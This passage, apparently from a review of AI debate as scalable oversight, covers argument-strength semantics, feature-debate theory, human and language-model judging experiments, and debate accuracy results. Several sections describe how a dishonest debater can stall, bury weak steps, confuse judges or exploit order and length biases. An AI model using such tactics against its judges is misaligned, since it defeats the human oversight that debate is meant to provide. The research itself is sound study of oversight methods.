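Alaska's label flips at every move, but with base scores of 0.5 its DF-QuAD strength changes less each time and would approach one third if the chain continued. The debate therefore appears to be converging on an answer.

The base scores cause this. If every argument in a chain has base score *b*, the arguments alternately raise and lower Alaska's strength, the *n*th by *bⁿ*. For any *b* below 1, the changes shrink and the strength approaches *b*/(1 + *b*).

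| Base score | 1 argument | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.819 | 0.163 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |

The arguments and attacks are the same in every row, so the limit of one third results from setting the base scores to 0.5 and gives no information about Alaska. In a chain of 100 arguments Alaska is out, and in a chain of 101 it is in, but with base scores of 0.5 its strengths in the two chains differ by less than 10⁻³⁰.

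The damping also rewards bad objections. Alice's point about the passport raises Alaska's strength from 0.25 to 0.375, and Bob's refutation lowers it only to 0.3125. Alice keeps half of her gain even if the expedited service settles the matter. A debater therefore benefits from hiding the weak step of a case deep in the argument, where exposing it will hardly affect the score.

A human judge can also give a gradual verdict, in the form of a probability. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used this method so that judges could express low confidence when a debate was confusing or impossible to decide. Unlike a DF-QuAD score, a probability can allow for replies that nobody had time to make. After three moves, a judge who thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob has a good answer about the passport should give Alaska about 40%. Asking for a probability is the most informative of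 the rules if the judge is good at guessing what remains unsaid. But a debater who is clearly losing can gain by confusing the judge, since confusion pushes the probability back towards 50%.

### Arguments that keep crossing the line

Someone may have to set a threshold to turn a score into a decision. Ganguly and colleagues define several ways an argument can behave as a dialogue grows. An argument is *safe* if its strength reaches the threshold at every stage, and *live* if it reaches it at the last stage. It *oscillates* if it crosses the threshold at least once. Every safe argument is live, but a live argument may have spent most of the dialogue below the threshold.

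The description of Alaska over the four moves depends heavily on where the threshold is.

| Threshold | Times Alaska crosses it | Safe? | Live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0.3 | 2 | no | yes |
| one third | 3 | no | no |
| 0.4 | 1 | no | no |

With a threshold of one third, Alaska's score would cross the threshold at every move, however long the chain became, even though the changes would soon be too small to matter. With a threshold of 0.2, Alaska is safe throughout, although its grounded label after four moves is "out". Safety is therefore a sign of stability under a particular scoring rule, and doesn't prove that an argument is right. A capped debate with a threshold tests only whether an argument is live, so the last speaker needs to move the score across the threshold just once.

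Apart from dialogues with a single stage, Ganguly and colleagues can guarantee stability only when new arguments never attack or support existing ones. Under DF-QuAD, or any similar rule that calculates an argument's strength from its attackers and supporters, the existing arguments then keep their strengths, so none of them crosses the threshold. But a move in a debate is meant to affect an earlier argument, so the guarantee doesn't cover the arguments in dispute.

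A wider guarantee would be hard to get. In one of their examples, steadily raising the base score of one argument first strengthens a second argument and then weakens it, while doing the reverse to a third. So even if we knew that the next move would strengthen a particular argument, we might not know whether the disputed claim would get stronger or weaker.

### When a perfect judge hears only the truth

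Labels and scores leave out what the judge expects to hear next. Kovařík and Carey include this expectation in their model of *feature debates*. A list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features, describes the world, and the question is about a quantity that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time. The debater who starts is chosen at random.

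The analysis assumes, generously, that the debaters never lie, because the judge could check a feature and punish a false claim. It also assumes that the judge begins with the correct probabilities for every possible world and updates them perfectly. When the moves run out, the judge's estimate is the average answer over the worlds that are still possible, weighted by their probabilities. Each debater wants to be closer to that estimate than the other debater is.

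If the answer depends on *K* features, a debate of 2*K* moves always leads to the truth under optimal play, because an honest debater gets *K* of those moves and can reveal every relevant feature alone. With two fewer moves, the result can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose a claim is true only if ten particular features all equal 1, and they do. The honest debater needs ten moves to prove it, while the opponent can stall by talking about irrelevant features. If each side gets only nine moves, the judge sees only nine of the ten features. A judge who thought each feature was as likely to be 0 as 1 would then give the claim a 50% chance of being true, and one who thought a value of 1 was very unlikely would put the chance near zero. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

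The judge may also learn nothing until the end. In Kovařík and Carey's odd-or-even question, if each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge stays at 50% until the debaters have revealed every relevant feature. If they have too few moves to do that, the best answer for both is "50%", which is certainly wrong.

A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with a very unlikely problem and an equally unlikely remedy. In the holiday debate, the problem might be an airline strike and the remedy a replacement flight. Neither affects the judge's estimate until someone mentions it. When the dishonest debater truthfully reveals the problem, the estimate collapses, and the honest debater has to use a move to reveal the remedy. In a worse version, explaining away one problem takes several moves. If it takes five, two problems use up all ten of the honest debater's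 moves in a 20-move debate, leaving none for the original question.

Under optimal play in this model, speaking second is never a disadvantage, which is why Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the speakers as a check. If the swap moves the judge's final estimate from 0.3 to 0.7, at least one of those estimates is wrong by 0.2 or more. But an estimate that stays the same may still be badly wrong. If the honest debater needs ten moves and has only nine, the judge reaches the same wrong estimate whoever goes first.

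### When it is safe to stop early

Kovařík and Carey also identify questions on which a short debate comes close to the truth. In one kind, each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. Each move reveals only one binary digit of a feature. If the largest possible difference between answers is 1, the error is at most 1/16 after 32 moves and about 0.001 after 200. Stalling achieves little because debaters cannot keep finding new problems that matter.

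The other kind involves independent pieces of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. We can measure the judge's belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. Zero means 50%, and each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has heard. Both debaters then do best by using their strongest evidence, and the order of speaking makes no difference. If the debate stops too soon, the error in log-odds is the difference between the amounts of evidence the two sides have left.

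The judge can sometimes stop before the cap without changing the verdict. Suppose Alice says yes and Bob says no. Each has ten moves and presents their strongest evidence first. After six moves each, the log-odds are 5 in Alice's favour, and Bob's latest point was worth 1. His four remaining points can be worth at most 4 in total, so he can't catch up. Bob also has a reason not to save his best evidence, because the judge might stop before he uses it.

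In the holiday debate, though, the judge can't infer from the strength of Bob's earlier arguments how much his next one will matter. The expedited service doesn't help Bob until Alice raises the passport, and then it decides the verdict.

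## How closely do human and AI judges follow the formal valuation?

The rules for unfinished debates assume the judge can at least tell which of the arguments heard so far still stand. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people can do this, and more recently whether language models can. Most experiments with people concern reinstatement. If Bob refutes Alice's objection to Bali, a judge who follows the labels should trust the argument for Bali as much as before she objected.

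### A defended argument recovers only partly

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, approached 20 people in Dubai, in places such as offices and shopping malls, and gave them short arguments like these:

- **A:** Alex's car battery is not working, so the car will halt.
- **B:** Alex's battery was changed today, so it is working.
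- **C:** The garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

Participants rated how sure they were that the car would halt, from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), after reading A alone, then with B, then with C as well. Over six sets of arguments, the average rating was 5.9 for A alone, 4.0 after the objection (B) and 5.2 after the reply (C).

The reply therefore restored about 63% of what the objection had removed. It should have restored everything under the grounded labelling, and only a third under the categoriser. Under DF-QuAD, the share restored equals the strength of the reply, so these people's reactions roughly match the DF-QuAD result for a reply of strength 0.63.

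The replies may have been too weak. When 18 other people rated the conclusions of the objections, they gave an average of 5.1 after reading the objection alone and 4.1 after also reading the reply. A rating of 4 means "as false as true", so the replies left them unsure about the objections, whereas the labels are based on the assumption that a reply defeats its target. Rahwan and colleagues offer another explanation, that reading one objection reminds people of others that nobody has answered.

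Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the experiment with 103 people and again found that confidence recovered only partly, averaging 5.61 at the start and 5.21 at the end. To test the explanation about other objections, they showed a second group all three arguments at once, so that no objection would come as a surprise. That group's average was 5.12, which was not significantly different. A third group first read general versions of all three points, for example that a car halts if its battery isn't working. These people were more confident throughout, but their confidence still fell from the first rating to the last.

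People may also have read the arguments as a different graph. "The battery is not working" and "the battery is working" contradict each other, so a reader could take the attack to run both ways. If all the attacks run both ways, the grounded labelling leaves every argument undecided. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, tested this on 27 students and 14 experts on argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the experts saw Rahwan and colleagues' one-way attacks as one-way.

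Whatever the cause, an objection still did some harm after the other side had answered it. If judges in debates react the same way, a debater can gain by raising an objection even when the opponent will refute it. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that a persuasive AI agent may do better to avoid subjects that could bring up an objection, even one it can answer. An honest debater who wanted to inform the judge would often have to raise those subjects.

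A much larger experiment seems to contradict these results. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, asked 1,048 people in Britain and the United States to rate the strength of three arguments from 1 to 5. In one version, A says that it won't rain today, B points to the clouds, and C answers that these are cumulus clouds, which don't produce rain. Someone who accepts reinstatement should rate A above B, and C at least as high as A. Across the four groups, only 10.3% to 16.5% of people did. Random ratings would fit this pattern 16% of the time.

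In the group that read about the rain without seeing a graph, the average ratings were 2.30 for A, 3.16 for B and 4.14 for C. Showing people the graph made no significant difference. A is a bare claim, while B and C both give reasons. Nobody rated A before reading B and C, so we can't tell from the experiment whether C helped it. A could have recovered most of its original strength when C refuted B and still have been rated below B. Both results may therefore be right, but a judge who compared A's rating with B's would side with the wrong speaker.

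### Which semantics predicts people's answers?

All the standard semantics agree about a simple chain, so researchers have used graphs with loops to distinguish them. In one of these, the shared-target graph, two arguments attack each other and both attack a third, which attacks a fourth. Sceptical reasoning under preferred semantics accepts the fourth argument, but grounded semantics doesn't.

The fourth argument in Rahwan and colleagues' second experiment, which had 47 participants, is that Cody can't escape by flying because Cody doesn't fly. The objection is that Cody is a bird. One reply is that Cody is a rabbit, and another is that Cody is a cat. Two conflicting replies restored people's confidence in the original argument as well as a single reply did, whether or not they thought one of the two was better. This favours preferred semantics over grounded semantics.

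Cramer and Guillaume gave 130 students sets of arguments that attacked one another. Most people in their pilot studies had understood these attacks as intended. The students marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed it in small groups, and answered again. In one set, an old encyclopaedia says that amylase is an enzyme and a later article denies it. Two laboratories then reply that amylase is an enzyme, but they disagree about whether it is biologically active.

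Only two of the four arguments get different labels under grounded and preferred semantics. For the scientific example, every final answer about those two arguments matched preferred semantics. For examples about a calculation tool, 97.5% matched preferred and 2.5% matched grounded. For news reports, the figures were 67.5% and 27.5%, perhaps because one report said that Donald Trump had shot a lion, which some students may have found hard to believe regardless of the graph. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, similarly found that people agreed with the formal status in most cases, and that the exceptions seemed to come from background knowledge.

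These answers conflict with Horty's report that most people he asked distrusted the floating conclusion in his inheritance example. The subject matter may explain the difference. If one laboratory is wrong about whether amylase is active, there is still little reason to doubt that it is an enzyme, but if one sibling is wrong about who inherits which parent's money, the other may well be wrong too.

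Cramer and Guillaume also replaced the mutual attack with a cycle of three arguments, c, d and e. All three attack b, and b attacks a. Grounded and preferred semantics leave all five arguments undecided. *CF2* semantics, which Baroni, Giacomin and Guida proposed in 2005, follows the arrows through the graph and treats each group of arguments linked by loops as a unit. Within a group, it accepts as many arguments as it can without conflict, even if they can't defend themselves. Here it can accept any one of c, d and e. Each of them defeats b, so it always accepts a.

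Of the final answers about a and b, 56% matched CF2, 12% matched the other two semantics and 32% matched neither. Only 25 students saw this graph, with only one set of arguments, so the evidence for CF2 over preferred semantics is weak.

*Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller analysis of the same experiment. The table shows how often each semantics predicted the students' answers over all three graphs. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

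| Answers | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, before discussion | 44.4% | 57.8% | 59.6% |
| Alone, after discussion | 49.2% | 68.0% | 72.4% |

The students had also drawn the attacks themselves, in sets of three to five short arguments. They drew only 64% of the attacks that the researchers intended when working alone, and 80% after discussion. Since a missed attack can reverse a verdict, discussion between judges may help. It didn't help Carro and colleagues' panels of identical AI judges, which gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

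*Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) describes a later experiment in which grounded semantics did better. Sixty-one students judged 60 arguments in 12 graphs, most of them more complicated than in the earlier experiment. The arguments came from islanders who each said where treasure was buried or called another islander untrustworthy. CF2 predicted 75.5% of the answers, grounded semantics 75.0% and preferred semantics 68.4%.

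But the grounded labelling left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" for every argument would have matched it 80% of the time. Cramer and Guillaume think many students did something like this because the task was hard. They looked separately at 27 students who mostly followed the rules common to all the semantics but sometimes departed from the grounded labels. CF2 matched these students' answers 79.8% of the time, and grounded semantics 73.1%.

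Some researchers have begun to design semantics around such findings. In *Computational argumentation* (2024), Kakas, Michael and Dietz describe Cramer and van der Torre's SCF2, which follows principles meant to match what people consider a rational judgement. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues doubt that experiments alone can settle how people *ought* to judge arguments. People are also bad at reasoning about probability, and few would revise probability theory to fit their mistakes. I think they are right, but anyone who designs a debate still has to know which mistakes the judge is likely to make.

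### Can language models value arguments without seeing the graph?

Sanayei and colleagues tested whether language models could work out the strength of arguments from the text of a debate. They used 325 arguments from the play *Twelve Angry Men* and DebatePedia, an online encyclopaedia of arguments for and against proposals. They removed the record of which arguments attacked or supported which, and listed the arguments in their original order. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) ranked the arguments in each debate from strongest to weakest.

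The researchers compared these rankings with scores from QuAD, the rule that DF-QuAD was designed to improve. The table gives the average correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

| Debate | Arguments | Plain prompt | Three worked examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebatePedia | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
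| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

With a plain prompt, the rankings were almost unrelated to the formal scores. Worked examples brought them closer in every case, but the longer acts remained harder.

Like the students, the models struggled partly because they had trouble finding the attacks and supports between arguments. The researchers asked the models to list these links, and scored the lists from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalises both missing and invented links. The average score on DebatePedia was 0.31 without examples and 0.71 with three. Prompts that helped the models find the links also tended to produce better rankings.

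The models also relied on the order of the arguments. Sanayei and colleagues shuffled them without changing the graph, so every QuAD score stayed the same. With worked examples, Llama 3's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

Models have improved greatly since, so the figures are out of date. But training a model to reason step by step did not solve the problem at the time. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, did about as well as the best of the other four models on the play but worse than all of them on DebatePedia, and it often did not follow the required output format.

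A low correlation doesn't always mean the model made a mistake, either. QuAD gave every argument a base score of 0.5, so a model could score worse for recognising a factual error and ranking the argument low. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by using puzzles about witnesses, where background knowledge doesn't help. In one, Alice says the train is late, Bob and Charlie each say she is lying, and Dan says Charlie is lying. Dan's statement defeats Charlie's accusation, but nobody disputes Bob's, so a judge should not believe Alice.

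Each puzzle has a single correct answer and can be any length. If the puzzles are unbranched chains, half of odd length and half of even length, a model that always answered that the first witness should be believed would score 50%. Only a score well above that would show that the model was following the attacks.

### Does following the arguments lead to the truth?

Agreement with a semantics and accuracy about the world need separate tests. A judge may label every argument as the semantics requires and still believe in a passport service that doesn't exist. A judge who already knows how the passport office works may reach the right answer while ignoring the debate.

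Two experiments from 2024 set the pattern for measuring accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues had models argue about a text that the judge couldn't read. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for weaker AI judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text hidden from the judge. Results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information.

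The next table compares Khan and colleagues' results with those from Irving and colleagues' pixel game and Carro and colleagues' debates for non-experts. The last column shows the share of the judge's errors that disappeared.

| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Image classifier | 59.4% | 88.9% | 73% |
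| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People | 60% | 88% | 70% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Weaker AI models | 48% | 76% | 54% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 28% |

The baselines differ because the classifier saw random pixels, while Carro and colleagues' participants relied on their first impressions. But debate helped most where the judge had evidence that a debater couldn't fake. The classifier saw only true pixels, and Khan and colleagues' judges could see which quotations came from the hidden text. Carro and colleagues' participants started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only slightly above it.

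The 2026 results for AI judges are also mixed. Carro and colleagues found that weaker models, unlike people, did not correct their judgements through debate. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped in three of five pairs of models. The two papers may disagree because Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and logic puzzles, which are easier to check than a claim about an unfamiliar technology.

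### Do length, order and the last word matter?

The theory of capped debates predicts that extra moves stop mattering once the cap is high enough, and that until then the verdict depends on who moves last.

Elasky and colleagues saw no measurable effect when they removed the later rebuttals. This fits the theory if the first critique usually settled the matter. It also fits a judge that decided after the first critique and ignored the rest. Comparing verdicts under consecutive caps could help separate the two explanations.

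The evidence about speaking last is stronger. Going second helped the honest program in the pixel game, mostly when the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* also reports a bias towards the second debater.

The second debater could win more often because it has a good reply that the first debater has no chance to answer, as the theory predicts, or because the judge favours whatever it read last. In their shuffling test, Sanayei and colleagues found that order can affect a model even when the arguments stay the same, although they measured rankings rather than verdicts. Showing judges the same finished arguments in different orders would isolate their bias. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues raise the possibility that people instead cling to what they read first. They couldn't rule this out because their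 participants always read A first.

A judge may favour longer arguments, as Kenton and colleagues' judge did. In Sanayei and colleagues' experiment, length also affected how well models ranked arguments. With a plain prompt on DebatePedia, the correlation was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments and 0.11 for the third quarter. When the prompt included three worked examples, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.69 for every quarter.

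Position had a more persistent effect. Even with those examples, the correlation was 0.41 for the earliest quarter of arguments and between 0.51 and 0.72 for the later quarters. Early arguments may be harder to value because their strength can depend on a long series of later ones. In a debate, the judge has to value the opening answer, which is the earliest argument.

### How well did the debaters play?

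The formal results assume optimal play, and debaters have probably fallen short of it. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a similar gain from training. Training would have helped little if the debaters had already been choosing the best available moves.

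Accuracy alone can't separate the debaters' mistakes from the judges'. More than two in five of Carro and colleagues' human verdicts were wrong, and in those cases the honest debater may have missed a decisive reply, or the judge may have failed to recognize one. The second explanation is plausible because the students, in their drawings, overlooked many attacks that were in front of them.

Having two models debate witness puzzles could separate these failures. The tester knows the whole graph, so a program can calculate the best move at every turn and count how often a debater turns a winning position into a losing one. It can also check whether the judge labels the arguments correctly. Questions about physics or public policy don't come with such a graph, and models that do well on the puzzles might still debate those questions badly.
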